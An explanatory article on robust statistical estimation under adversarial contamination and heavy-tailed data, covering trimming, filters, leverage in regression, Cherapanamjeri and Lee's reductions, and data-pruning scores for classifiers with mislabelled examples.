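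It helps more to know that the noise is symmetric, or to know its distribution. In either case, the contamination error in the same paper falls from σ√ε to σε, which is 0.01 in the example. An adversary who pulls in only the largest values would then leave a visibly lopsided sample.

In many dimensions, the contamination error depends on how the method combines the coordinates. Lugosi and Mendelson's multivariate estimator applies limits along every direction, and its contamination error is of order √(λε), where λ is the largest variance in any direction. For 1,000 independent coordinates with variance 1 and ε = 1%, this is 0.1 times a constant, but the method is far too slow in that many dimensions. Catão and colleagues instead shorten each observation's distance from κ, which takes time proportional to the size of the dataset. Their bound contains √(Tr(Σ)ε), which is 3.2 in the same example.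 Filters were designed to avoid this weakness of capping by length.

Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *Robust dimension-free estimation of simple random tensors*, extend trimming from means to averages of products of r coordinates. The covariance matrix is the case r = 2. If a variable's tail falls like u^(−q), the tail of its r-th power falls like u^(−q/r), so the tail calculation above suggests an error of order ε^(1−r/q). They prove upper and lower bounds of this order, up to constants, for data with q finite moments. With eight finite moments and ε = 1%, the error is of order 0.03 for a covariance matrix and 0.1 for products of four coordinates. Their proof also shows that trimming and capping nearly agree when, in every direction, the number of observations beyond the cap is at most the number trimmed from each end. The estimator is not practical to compute in high dimensions.

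### When ε is unknown

Few analysts know the contamination rate ε, but an upper limit is enough. Lugosi and Mendelson note that their guarantee still holds if the analyst uses an overestimate of ε, although the error bound then depends on the overestimate instead of the true rate. Because the bound grows with the square root of the rate, assuming 4% when the true rate is 1% roughly doubles the bound.

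Underestimating the rate of bad records can be much worse when the limits come from the data. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records are wrong, all of them enormous, but the analyst assumes a rate of 1% and deletes 106 values from each end. The remaining 94 bad records can move the average arbitrarily far. Capping at the same ranks fails too, because the upper limit is then a bad value. A cap at a fixed distance from a robust centre avoids this. In the first table, a cap chosen for a quarter of the true rate gives a total of 0.25, the same as a cap chosen for four times the true rate.

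Overestimating ε is therefore safer than underestimating it when using ranks, but the resulting loss depends on the data. Deleting 9% from each end of a clean Gaussian sample reduces efficiency by about 5%, the same loss as with Huber's usual cap. If the large claims in the insurer's file are real, deleting just 1% from each end removes two thirds of the mean.

Some methods try to choose the amount of protection from the data. Minsker and Ndaoud double the number of blocks until a typical block's standard deviation is no more than a fixed multiple of a robust estimate of σ. Their method does not require knowing the number of outliers, and its contamination error is of order σ√ε as long as outliers make up no more than a quarter of the sample and do not depend on the clean data. The constants again depend on the clean distribution. Some assumption about that distribution is unavoidable, because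 the insurer's file looks the same whether ε is zero or 1%.

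## Whether protection against one kind of outlier covers the other

An insurer who cannot tell wrong claims from rare real ones would like a single method that is safe in both cases. A method that protects against an adversary also works on uncorrupted heavy-tailed data, with some loss of precision. But protection against heavy tails does not guarantee protection against an adversary, even though the best possible errors in the two models look almost identical.

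### Matching rates

The table gives the best error rates for three tasks, ignoring constants. The data are scaled so that the largest variance in any direction is 1, and Tr(Σ) is again the sum of the coordinates' variances. For a covariance matrix, the error is the largest error in the estimated variance along any direction. For regression, it is the distance between the estimated and true coefficients when the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

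| Task | Assumed of the clean data | Share ε corrupted, 90% confidence | No corruption, failure probability δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Finite variance | √(Tr(Σ)/n) + √ε | √(Tr(Σ)/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) |
| Covariance matrix | Bounded fourth moments | √(Tr(Σ)/n) + √ε | √(Tr(Σ)/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) |
| Linear regression | Bounded fourth moments of the inputs, finite noise variance | √(d/n) + √ε | √(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) |

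In every row, replacing ε by log(1/δ)/n turns the contamination rate into the heavy-tailed one, as Cherapanamjeri and Lee point out. With 10,000 observations, requiring a failure probability of one in a million therefore affects the rate as much as about 14 corrupted records. Corrupting 1% of the observations affects it as much as requiring a failure probability of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

A simple count suggests why log(1/δ) behaves like a number of bad records. If a region is so far out that a sample contains one observation from it on average, about one sample in a million contains nine or more. An analyst who wants to be right in all but one sample in a million therefore has to allow for roughly nine misleading values, even though all of them are genuine.

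The table compares the best achievable errors, and different estimators may achieve them in the two models. The analyst also chooses δ but has to accept the ε in the data, and collecting more data cannot reduce it.

The match also depends on assuming very little about the clean data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, studied data with known covariance and k bounded moments, for k of at least 4. Contamination then adds only ε^(1−1/k) to the error, as it does for the trimmed mean in one dimension, while the confidence term stays at √(log(1/δ)/n), which is already the Gaussian rate. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, found a similar dependence on moments when data arrive in batches and whole batches may be bad. If σ is 1, each batch holds 100 observations and 1%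 of batches are bad, contamination adds about 0.01 to the error with a finite variance and 0.001 with four finite moments.

### Honest extremes treated as contamination

A heavy-tailed sample resembles a contaminated one if the analyst counts its most extreme values as the contamination. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* makes this precise by drawing a ball of radius R around the mean. The distribution is well behaved inside the ball, and the paper treats the part outside as Huber's arbitrary distribution. Choosing R, like choosing a cap, requires balancing bias against the effect of erratic values.

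In one dimension with finite variance, the best radius is of order σ√(n/log(1/δ)), close to where Catoni's curve starts to bend. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction log(1/δ)/n of the distribution lies outside this radius, which is the exchange rate in the table. For the insurer, with δ = 1%, the radius is about 4.7 standard deviations for a file of 100 claims and 47 for one of 10,000. A real claim of 20,000 lies ten standard deviations from the mean, so it is treated as contamination in the small file but as ordinary data in the large one.

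This split is too crude for high-dimensional data. An analyst who knew the true mean could discard observations by their distance from it. With 1,000 independent coordinates of variance 1, 10,000 observations and δ at one in a million, the best possible error is about 0.35, ignoring constants. If the variance is finite but nothing more is assumed, discarding by distance adds another 0.21. The total is still much lower than the 1.2 for the geometric median of block means, and with four bounded moments the extra term becomes negligible in large samples.

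Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia found a better set of observations to keep. They proved that, except with probability δ, deleting a share of order ε + log(1/δ)/n leaves a stable set, the kind of well-behaved subset that the filter's guarantees require. The deleted share includes both planted values and honest extremes, so the filter doesn't have to distinguish them. Any algorithm that relies only on stability then comes close to the best error in both models at once. Its sampling term is too large by a factor of at most √(log d), which is 2.6 for 1,000 dimensions.

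Running such an algorithm on block means instead of single observations removes that factor. This produced the first polynomial-time method with the optimal rate under strong contamination, and answered a question that Lugosi and Mendelson had left open. But with block means, the contamination error stays at √ε even on Gaussian data, where the plain filter does better.

Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, explained the overlap through two definitions of a centre. In research on contamination, the centre is a point around which the data have small variance in every direction under some permitted set of weights. In Lugosi and Mendelson's heavy-tailed estimator, it is a point close to most of the block means along every direction. Hopkins, Li and Zhang proved that a point satisfying either definition also satisfies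 the other, up to constants.

One half of their proof needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose that along some line at least 40% of the points lie 10r or more from a candidate centre. Weights that can remove at most 30% of the points leave at least a tenth of all the points in that distant group, which contributes at least (0.1/0.7) × 100r², or about 14r², to the variance around the centre. A centre with a small weighted variance therefore cannot be that far from 40% of the points along any line. For the converse, they start from a combination of directions that makes the variance large under every permitted weighting. They then draw a random direction from that combination and show that sometimes many points are far from the centre along that direction alone.

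A filter applied to block means therefore solves the heavy-tailed problem, and so does a version of gradient descent. The proof uses 800 log(1/δ) blocks, where δ is the failure probability. For a failure probability of one in a million, that is about 11,000 blocks, more than the 10,000 observations in the running example. Hopkins and colleagues did not try to reduce the constants, so the result shows why algorithms for contaminated data also work for heavy tails, but it does not give a usable margin of error.

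### Estimators built for both models

Other researchers designed estimators for both kinds of outlier from the start. Depersin and Lecué (2021), in *On the robustness to adversarial corruption and to heavy-tailed data*, revived the Stahel–Donoho estimator from the 1980s. For each candidate centre, it computes the distance from the median along every direction, divided by the median absolute deviation in that direction, and takes the largest value as the candidate's score. The estimate is the candidate with the lowest score.

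Because the method measures each direction on its own scale, it adapts to data that vary much more in some directions than in others. Depersin and Lecué measured the error on the same scales and proved a bound of order √(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) plus a term for contamination. For Gaussian data, that term is ε. For data with only a finite variance, they apply the method to block means, and the term is √ε under a mild condition on the quartiles of those means. The term can be ε even for data with tails so heavy that the mean does not exist, provided that the distribution has a well-defined centre and enough of it lies near that centre.

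The obstacle is computing the estimate. The exact algorithm that Depersin and Lecué cite takes time of order K^(d+1) log K for K points in d dimensions, which makes it impractical beyond five dimensions. With 100 block means in five dimensions, K^(d+1) is a trillion. Standard software includes approximate versions, but Depersin and Lecué knew of no proof that these come close to the exact answer.

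Work on covariance estimation developed similarly. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy (2022), in *Covariance Estimation*, and Oliveira and Rico (2022), in *Improved covariance estimation*, independently found estimators that handle both corrupted and heavy-tailed data and match the accuracy of the sample covariance matrix on Gaussian data. *Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (2022) proposes an estimator that standard numerical methods can compute, and analyses it separately for corrupted and heavy-tailed data.

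### From an adversary to heavy tails

These results concern particular algorithms. In *Heavy-tailed Estimation is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2025) asked whether an estimator's guarantee in one model implies a guarantee in the other, regardless of how the estimator works.

Their first theorem covers any estimation problem with independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a deterministic estimator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 9/10, whatever an adversary does to a share ε of the sample. "Acceptable" can mean anything the analyst likes, such as lying within a stated distance of the truth. On an uncorrupted sample of size n, the estimator then gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−ε²n), so for a fixed ε the failure probability falls exponentially as n grows.

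To prove this, call a sample safe if the estimator's answer stays acceptable after any εn changes. By assumption, at least nine samples in ten are safe. If another sample is within εn changes of a safe one, an adversary could have turned the safe sample into it, so the estimator's answer on it must also be acceptable. The estimator can therefore fail only on samples more than εn changes away from every safe sample.

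Such samples are extremely rare. Let H be the Hamming distance from a random sample to the nearest safe one, meaning the smallest number of records that would have to change to make the sample safe. Because the records are independent and changing one alters H by at most one, McDiarmid's inequality implies that H falls t or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2t²/n). The same bound holds for rising t or more above it.

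The downward bound shows that the average of H, written A, is small. H is zero, and therefore A below its average, in at least 90% of samples, so 0.9 ≤ e^(−2A²/n). This gives A ≤ 0.23√n, or at most 23 changes for 10,000 observations. If the estimator tolerates 10% corruption, it can fail only when H exceeds 1,000, which is at least 977 above the average. The upward bound limits the probability of this to about 10⁻⁸³.

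The insurer's real claims show the same clustering. A file of 10,000 claims contains 100 large ones on average, and about nine files in ten contain at most 113. A file would need 1,113 large claims to be 1,000 changes away from every one of those files.

The argument also covers samples with some corruption. If the estimator tolerates a share ε and the actual share is a smaller ε′, the failure probability is at most 2e^(−n(ε−ε′)²). With 10,000 observations, a method designed for 10% corruption but applied to data with only 5% fails with probability below 3 × 10⁻¹¹. A 90% confidence guarantee therefore greatly understates the method's reliability whenever the analyst has overestimated the corruption by a reasonable margin.

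### The price of a general argument

From the table, a one-in-a-million guarantee on 10,000 observations seemed to require tolerating about 14 changes. The Hamming argument requires tolerating 286, because the failure probability depends on ε² rather than ε. An estimator set to tolerate 286 bad records has an error of order 0.17σ, compared with the sub-Gaussian rate of 0.037σ. At ε = 1%, the argument shows only that the failure probability is at most about 30%, which is worse than the 10% it started from.

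No proof could remove the square for every problem, because it is necessary for the median of one-dimensional Gaussian data. Contamination shifts that median by only about ε, and on clean data its random error exceeds a distance of that order with probability roughly e^(−ε²n), up to a constant in the exponent. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia obtained the better dependence for finite-variance data by relying on how stability-based algorithms work.

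For this reason, Cherapanamjeri and Lee state their optimality results for a constant ε and a δ that falls exponentially with n. Under those conditions, the difference between ε and ε² affects only the constants, and an optimal robust estimator of a mean, a covariance matrix or regression coefficients is also optimal for heavy tails. Ng and colleagues cite the result for means without those conditions, which makes it sound more useful at ordinary confidence levels than it is.

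### A heavy-tailed estimator with a planted weakness

The reverse implication fails. Catoni's estimator gives a hint of this, because its curve never stops growing. Suppose an analyst tunes it for 10,000 observations and a one-in-a-million failure probability, and an adversary moves 1% of the observations a million standard deviations away. The estimate then shifts by about 4σ. Discarding absurd values beforehand would prevent this. To find out whether such a simple repair always exists, Cherapanamjeri and Lee built an estimator that is much harder to repair:

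1. Set ε = log(4/δ)/n, the share of the data that honest bad luck might spoil.
2. Find the centre around which permitted weights, which can remove up to a share ε, make the largest variance in any direction as small as possible.
3. Along each direction, sort the data and compute a smoothed spread. This is the square root of a weighted average of squared distances from the centre, where the observation ranked i from the nearer end has a weight proportional to e^(−Cεn/i) for some constant C.
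4. Move the centre by √ε times the largest spread, along the direction where that spread occurs.

The estimator has two versions, which move the centre in opposite directions. The move is a deliberate weakness that does not improve the estimate but is harmless as long as the data are uncontaminated.

The weights in step 3 reduce the effect of the most extreme values without removing it. With εn = 100 and C = 1, the tenth most extreme value on a side has about 1/22,000 of a full weight, the hundredth has 37% and the thousandth has 90%. This reduction is enough for honest samples because of a property that Cherapanamjeri and Lee call logarithmic tail decay.

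A rough calculation in one dimension shows where the property comes from. By Chebyshev's inequality, an honest observation lies more than tσ/√ε from the mean with probability at most ε/t². The probability that m observations all do so is roughly t^(−2m), ignoring smaller factors. If the analyst can neglect events rarer than e^(−εn), m can be at most about εn/(2 log t). This limit falls as the distance grows, in inverse proportion to log t.

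The weights offset what remains, because an observation ranked m or closer to the end has a weight of at most e^(−Cεn/m), which is t^(−2C), while its squared distance grows only like t². A large enough C therefore keeps its contribution bounded. Cherapanamjeri and Lee prove a version that holds in all directions at once. With εn = 100, at most 67 observations lie beyond a certain distance, 34 beyond 55 times that distance and 22 beyond 55 times that second distance. The spread therefore stays bounded, and the move in step 4 is no larger than the sub-Gaussian rate. Their analysis also removes the √(log d) factor for the centre in step 2.

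An adversary has no reason to spread planted values out in this way. Suppose εn = 100 and C = 1, and the adversary places 50 of 10,000 values at the same distance L on one side. The centre barely moves, because its weights can remove 100 observations. But the 50 values still have some weight in the spread, and step 4 moves the estimate by about L/700. If L is 7,000 standard deviations, the error is about ten standard deviations, and it grows without limit as L grows.

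### What a repair would have to do

A black-box reduction is a procedure that takes a corrupted sample and produces a new dataset on which any optimal heavy-tailed estimator gives a good answer. It can delete, move or add points, but it cannot depend on which estimator is used afterward. The reduction in the first theorem is trivial because it returns the sample unchanged.

Cherapanamjeri and Lee's second theorem constrains any reduction in the other direction. Suppose an adversary controls 10% of the data and the heavy-tailed estimator's target failure probability is exponentially small in n. At least 99% of the reduction's output must then form a stable set, with a mean near the true mean and bounded spread in every direction. But the adversary can ensure that no subset containing more than 90% of the corrupted sample is stable. The reduction must therefore delete nearly all the outliers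 or make them harmless.

The proof uses both versions of the estimator. A valid reduction must put both answers within some distance η of the true mean. The centre from step 2 is the midpoint of the two answers, so it is also within η of the true mean. The two answers are at most 2η apart, and the distance between them is 2√ε times the largest spread, so no direction has a spread above η/√ε.

Every observation has a substantial weight in the spread, except for a small fraction of εn observations at each end. So if the spread is small, deleting very few observations leaves a small variance along any one direction, but the observations to delete may differ from one direction to the next. Cherapanamjeri and Lee convert these deletions into one set of weights that works in every direction, using a refined form of the random-direction argument that Hopkins and colleagues borrowed from earlier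 work. The observations that keep at least half of the maximum weight form the stable set.

In one dimension, a reduction can easily meet this requirement by capping every value at a few standard deviations from the median. The outliers then lie close enough to the good data to be harmless. In many dimensions, capping the length of each vector doesn't change outliers that lie at an ordinary distance but share a direction. A reduction would have to find that direction, as the filter does.

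The theorem shows that a heavy-tailed guarantee alone does not imply robustness, but it doesn't show that heavy-tailed estimators are usually fragile. Median-of-means tolerates a limited number of planted values, and nobody would add step 4 to an estimator meant for real use. The theorem also doesn't rule out repairs designed for a particular estimator, and it applies only to the mean, whereas the first theorem covers any estimation problem.

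### Reading a robustness guarantee

A bound that holds under strong contamination also protects against unlucky samples of clean data, but only for the clean distributions it was proved for. The median estimates a Gaussian mean well under contamination, so by the first theorem it is also reliable on clean Gaussian data. The theorem doesn't help an insurer whose large claims are real, because the median doesn't reflect their size. A reader who sees "robust to 10% corruption" therefore needs to check whether the proof assumes Gaussian data or only a finite variance.

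The size of the error also carries over. When ε is 1%, a method can delete every real large claim, leaving the insurer's estimate 199 too low, and still satisfy a bound of order σ√ε. The theorem's near-certain guarantee would then allow an error this large. With 10,000 real claims and δ = 1%, Catoni's estimator guarantees an error of at most about 65. Readers who are confident that their data are uncontaminated do better with a method designed for heavy tails.

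The link can also fail when an algorithm makes random choices. An estimator that deliberately gave a wrong answer 5% of the time could still meet the 9/10 requirement, but no amount of data would bring its error rate below 5%. For this reason, the theorem does not cover the filter that deletes observations at random, though it can cover a version that reduces their weights by a fixed rule. Cherapanamjeri and Lee note that random choices do no harm if their probability of failure is small enough, such as e^(−n). The theorem's proof, like the one for median-of-means, also requires independent observations.

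### Whether heavy tails allow cheaper algorithms

Cherapanamjeri and Lee conclude that heavy-tailed estimation is "likely easier" and that new algorithms might avoid the computational barriers of the adversarial problem. Their theorems don't cover running times, so this is a conjecture. For estimating the mean, the two problems have differed little in running time so far. Hopkins and colleagues describe algorithms for both that take little longer than reading the data, unless the heavy-tailed version requires an extremely small failure probability δ.

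Regression with many inputs gives better evidence. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (Liu, Li and Caramanis, 2019) studies problems in which only k of d inputs matter. Its algorithm repeatedly estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, takes a step and keeps only the largest coefficients. When the data are heavy-tailed with bounded fourth moments, estimating each coordinate by median-of-means takes linear time and achieves the best possible rate with a sample of order k log d.

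For corrupted data, they replace median-of-means with a trimmed mean, which is almost as fast. The method then tolerates only a corrupted share of order 1/(√k log(nd)). With 10,000 observations and 1,000 inputs, that is about 2% when 10 inputs matter and 0.6% when 100 do, ignoring constants. The efficient methods they cite that tolerate a constant share need on the order of k² log d observations, and require the inputs to be uncorrelated or to have a sparse covariance matrix. Nobody has shown that a fast method for corrupted data must be this limited, but the gap is in the direction Cherapanamjeri and Lee predict.

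Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia cite hardness results suggesting that, under contamination, no efficient algorithm can improve on an error of order √ε without knowing the covariance or assuming that it is the same in every direction, even when the clean data have more than two bounded moments. The heavy-tailed problem has no such barrier, because efficient algorithms already achieve the Gaussian rate assuming only a finite variance.

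## Whether a wrong observation can be told from a rare good one

An insurer who has only a list of claim amounts cannot tell a mistyped 20,000 from a real one. Most records have other fields that can help, such as the type of building, since a claim of 20,000 is less surprising for a warehouse than for a garden shed.

### Extreme inputs

Regression predicts one quantity, the response, from others, the inputs. Suppose a building's claim cost is 2 times its floor area, plus noise with standard deviation 1. The insurer has records of nine small buildings with area 1 and a warehouse with area 10. It estimates the slope by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared residuals. For a line through the origin, the estimate is the sum of area × cost divided by the sum of the squared areas. Here the squared areas sum to 9 + 100 = 109.

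An observation's leverage is how far its fitted value moves when its response changes by one unit. Here it equals the squared area divided by 109, which is 0.92 for the warehouse and 0.009 for each small building. If the warehouse's cost is recorded correctly, the slope has a standard error of 0.096. Without the warehouse it is 0.33, and the insurer would need 100 more small buildings to bring it back to 0.096. But if a clerk enters the warehouse's cost as 0 instead of 20, the estimated slope falls from 2 to 0.17, ignoring the noise. An error of the same size in a small building's record would change the slope by 0.18.

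Capping the residuals does not help. In regression, Huber's estimator multiplies each capped residual by its input and finds the slope at which these products add up to zero. The warehouse's product can therefore be ten times as large as a small building's, and the other nine together cannot offset it. With the usual cap, the clerk's error reduces the slope to 0.12, a worse estimate than least squares gives. Median regression, which minimises the sum of the absolute residuals, gives a slope of exactly zero. *Robust Linear Regression* (Yu, Yao and Bai, 2014) gives the breakdown point of both methods as 1/n.

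Statisticians call a point with an extreme input a good leverage point if it lies near the line that most of the data follow, and a bad one if it does not. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) describes good leverage points as very valuable because they make the fit precise, while bad ones pull it in the wrong direction. The inputs alone may not distinguish the two. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) shows that in large samples, moderately corrupting an input barely changes its leverage.

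### Down-weighting extreme inputs

In the 1970s, statisticians began to limit the influence of extreme inputs directly. Mallows's 1975 method multiplies each capped residual by √(1 − leverage), which gives the warehouse a weight of 0.29. The clerk's error then reduces the slope only to 1.57. But the warehouse gets the same weight if its cost is correct, and this weighting then raises the variance of the estimated slope by about a third. According to Yu and colleagues, the breakdown point of such methods is at most 1/(p + 1) for p coefficients, or about 1% for a model with 100.

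Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, based the weights on how much each observation changes the fit, which depends on its leverage and its residual. The data covered house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, with 13 inputs such as crime and air pollution. One tract in Charlestown had more than ten times the average leverage. Its residual was slightly too small for it to count as an outlier, yet deleting the tract moved the crime coefficient by 1.59 standard errors and the tract's own fitted value by 1.66. Capping the residuals reduced the shift in the fitted value only to 1.20. Welsch's weights reduced it to 0.13, though they lose about 5% in efficiency on Gaussian data. They also revealed another influential tract that all the earlier checks had missed.

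Deleting five such tracts, all in the city of Boston, made the estimated effect of crime on house prices 60% stronger. Welsch warned that influential points "may be the only points with certain kinds of information", and did not conclude that the five were wrong.

Later methods keep or downweight an extreme input depending on whether its response agrees with the rest of the data. Least trimmed squares fits the line with the smallest total squared residual over about half of the observations. It has a breakdown point of one half, but Yu and colleagues put its efficiency at about 8%. The MM-estimator, introduced in 1987, starts from a highly robust fit, uses it to estimate the spread of the residuals, and refines the line with a redescending loss. It keeps the breakdown point of one half and can reach 95% efficiency, because a good leverage point loses little or no weight.

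The MM-estimator can therefore distinguish good leverage points from bad ones if the line that most of the data follow also holds at the extremes. If warehouses really cost twice as much per unit of area as small buildings, the estimator will reject the only record that shows this.

### Clean inputs and corrupted responses

An analyst who knows which fields can be wrong is in a better position. Suppose the insurer takes floor areas from an official register, so that only the costs, which clerks type in, can contain errors. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the most extreme inputs are then the most useful. In its model, the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, and each response is wrong with probability ε, whatever its input. An adversary may set a wrong response to any value after seeing the input.

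With one input, the method keeps only the observations whose input is at least t in absolute value and applies median regression to them. Bad responses can shift the line's height at any given input by only a limited amount, and the same shift changes the slope less when the input is further from zero.

To derive the error, let n(t) be the number of observations kept, and suppose for simplicity that all of them have inputs close to t or −t. In median regression, each observation pulls on the slope with a force equal to the size of its input, however large its residual. Three forces matter when the slope is wrong by r:

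1. The line misses the centre of the clean responses by rt. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the share of clean residuals on one side of the line then exceeds the share on the other by about 0.8rt/σ. This pulls the slope back towards the truth with a force of about n(t) × t × 0.8rt/σ.
2. The bad responses can all pull the other way, with a total force of εn(t) × t.
3. Chance differences between the two sides add a force of about √n(t) × t.

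The slope settles where the first force equals the sum of the other two. Dividing by n(t) × t gives 0.8rt/σ = ε + 1/√n(t), so

r ≈ 1.25 × (σ/t)(1/√n(t) + ε).

A higher threshold reduces the harm from bad responses but leaves fewer observations. The table shows this trade-off for a million observations with σ = 1 and ε = 10%, using the actual spread of inputs beyond t.

| Threshold t | Observations kept | Largest shift from bad responses | Typical random error |
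|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 45,500 | 0.058 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 63 | 0.033 | 0.041 |

With t = 3, the analyst ignores 99.7% of the data and more than halves the total error. Trimming would do the opposite and discard the extreme inputs first.

Under Huber contamination, which can affect inputs as well as responses, an error of order σε remains however large the sample is. With clean inputs, the analyst can raise t as the sample grows. If t = √(log n), roughly √n observations remain, so both terms of the bound shrink towards zero even if ε stays at 10%. The best threshold gives an error of order

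σ(1/√n + ε/√log(nε² + e)),

where e is 2.718. The improvement is slow. With a million observations and ε = 10%, the second term is about a third of ε. Halving it again would take about 10¹⁸ observations.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that no estimator can do better by more than a constant factor, because an adversary can hide the true slope at ordinary inputs. With ε = 10% and σ = 1, bad responses can make two Gaussian distributions of responses look identical if their centres are less than 0.28 apart. Two slopes that differ by 0.1 predict responses closer together than that at every input below 2.8. Those inputs make up 99.5% of the data, so an estimator can tell the slopes apart only from the remaining 0.5%.

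### Many inputs at once

Selecting observations by their distance from the centre doesn't work when there are many inputs. An observation with 1,000 independent standard Gaussian inputs is almost always at a distance of 31.6 from the centre, give or take about 2, so a distance threshold keeps either nearly all of the data or nearly none. But an observation can still be extreme in a particular direction, and Diakonikolas and colleagues use this by modifying a measure called regression depth.

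For a candidate set of coefficients and a direction v, they take the observations that lie at least t from the centre along v. They then find the share of the whole sample that is in this group and has a residual with the same sign as its position along v. The candidate's depth is the smallest such share over all directions. If the coefficients are wrong, most of the distant residuals have the opposite sign along the direction of the error, so the depth is low. The estimate is the candidate with the greatest depth, and with p inputs its error is of order

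σ(√(p/n) + ε/√log(nε²/p + e)),

compared with σ(√(p/n) + ε) under Huber contamination. Again, no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 1,000 inputs, a million observations and ε = 10%, the logarithm reduces the contamination term by a factor of only about 1.6.

Finding the deepest candidate requires searching over all directions, which is infeasible when p is large. Median regression on all the data is fast, but its contamination error is of order σε. Diakonikolas and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better.

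The first kind of evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages and include gradient descent and many M-estimators. To reduce the error to σδ, with δ well below ε, such an algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of p or extremely precise averages. That precision corresponds to a sample size of about p raised to a multiple of ε²/δ², so halving the target error quadruples the exponent. The proof constructs bad responses so that, at every value of the response, an algorithm must examine moments of order ε²/δ² or higher to distinguish the inputs from Gaussian ones. The second kind of evidence extends this barrier to tests based on low-degree polynomials.

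An algorithm outside both classes could still succeed, but these classes cover most standard techniques. Clean inputs therefore give a usable advantage when there are only a few of them. When there are hundreds, the data still contain the information, but nobody knows a practical way to extract it.

### When the advantage disappears

The advantage depends on errors being equally common at every input. If the error rate can vary with the input and only its average is fixed at ε, the best possible estimation error returns to σ(√(p/n) + ε). In the example with a million observations, only 0.27% have inputs beyond 3, so an adversary who can corrupt 10% of the responses can corrupt all of them. The insurer would have the same problem if one careless clerk handled all the warehouse claims.

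The advantage also disappears if some of the inputs are false, even if the false records can at most roughly double the number of observations at any input value. An earlier paper claimed to prove that clean inputs bring no improvement. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that its construction altered the inputs, so it did not apply to the case of clean inputs.

Ordinary measurement error can do similar harm. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) explains that measurement error makes an input vary without a matching change in the response, which flattens the estimated slope. An analyst who kept only the largest recorded inputs would keep many of the largest measurement errors.

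The problem is easier if the bad responses are unrelated to the inputs. The error is then of order σ√(p/n)/(1 − ε), which shrinks to zero in large samples even when most responses are wrong. Heavier-tailed inputs also help. For the Laplace distribution, whose tails decay more slowly than the Gaussian's, the contamination term is ε divided by the logarithm itself instead of its square root. In the one-input example, the divisor is 9.2 instead of 3.0. The shape of the tails doesn't affect the rate when all the responses are right, so extreme inputs are especially valuable when some responses are wrong.

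### Why a neural network may need to memorise

Image classifiers often learn from similar data, in which the photographs are genuine but some labels are wrong. However, they have no straight line to extend from common examples to rare ones. A photograph of an unusual breed of dog may be the only evidence in the training set of what that breed looks like.

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that models may have to memorise some training examples to be accurate. A model memorises an example if it predicts the example's label correctly only when that example is in its training set. The argument assumes that data come from many subtypes, a few common and many rare.

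Suppose that each of 1,000 rare subtypes makes up one ten-thousandth of all photographs, and that the training set contains 10,000 photographs. About 368 of these subtypes will appear exactly once in the training set, and together they account for 3.7% of future photographs. If a model can recognise them only by memorising their single examples, preventing it from memorising them lowers its accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points.

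A mislabelled photograph also looks like a single example of something unusual, so a model that memorises the rare subtypes will memorise errors too. If a fifth of the 368 examples have wrong labels, memorising all of them still gains about 2.9 points, since the model would have misclassified the subtypes with wrong labels anyway. The argument for memorising is weaker when a model can recognise a rare subtype from features it shares with common ones.

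Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on image classifiers later in 2020. They found that removing memorised examples from the training set reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. Other researchers looked instead for examples that were not needed for training.

### Scores that rank training examples

Data pruning removes part of a training set while trying to preserve the model's accuracy. The forgetting score, which Toneva and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a popular pruning score that ranks examples by how hard they are to learn. It counts how often the model goes from classifying an example correctly to misclassifying it during training. An example that the model never classifies correctly gets an infinite score.

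Paul and colleagues introduced the early-error score, or EL2N, in 2021. It is the average length of the model's error vector early in training. Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes. If the label is the first class, the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the vector's length is 0.37. If the label is the third class, the length rises to 1.16, whether the label is wrong or the photograph is an unusual but correctly labelled member of that class.

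Both research groups recommended removing low-scoring examples first, because they considered high-scoring ones more important. They also noticed that wrong labels tend to raise the scores. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested what happens when many labels are wrong. They used three training sets:

- 10,000 synthetic points from ten Gaussian classes;
- 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection;
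- 45,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

They averaged each score over ten networks, removed examples in small steps, and trained three new networks after each step. For comparison, they removed examples at random and in the reverse order of the scores.

With correct labels, about 40% of the synthetic points, 90% of the digits and 40% of the photographs (CIFAR-10) could be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. This was mostly because the data were redundant, not because of the scores. At those levels, removing data by score gave about 2 percentage points more accuracy than random removal on CIFAR-10, and a smaller gain on the other two sets.

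When nearly all the examples were removed, removing them at random worked better than removing them by either score, and keeping the lowest-scoring examples worked better than keeping the highest-scoring ones. An example that is redundant in a large training set can become essential once similar ones are removed. Its value depends on the rest of the data, as the warehouse's did.

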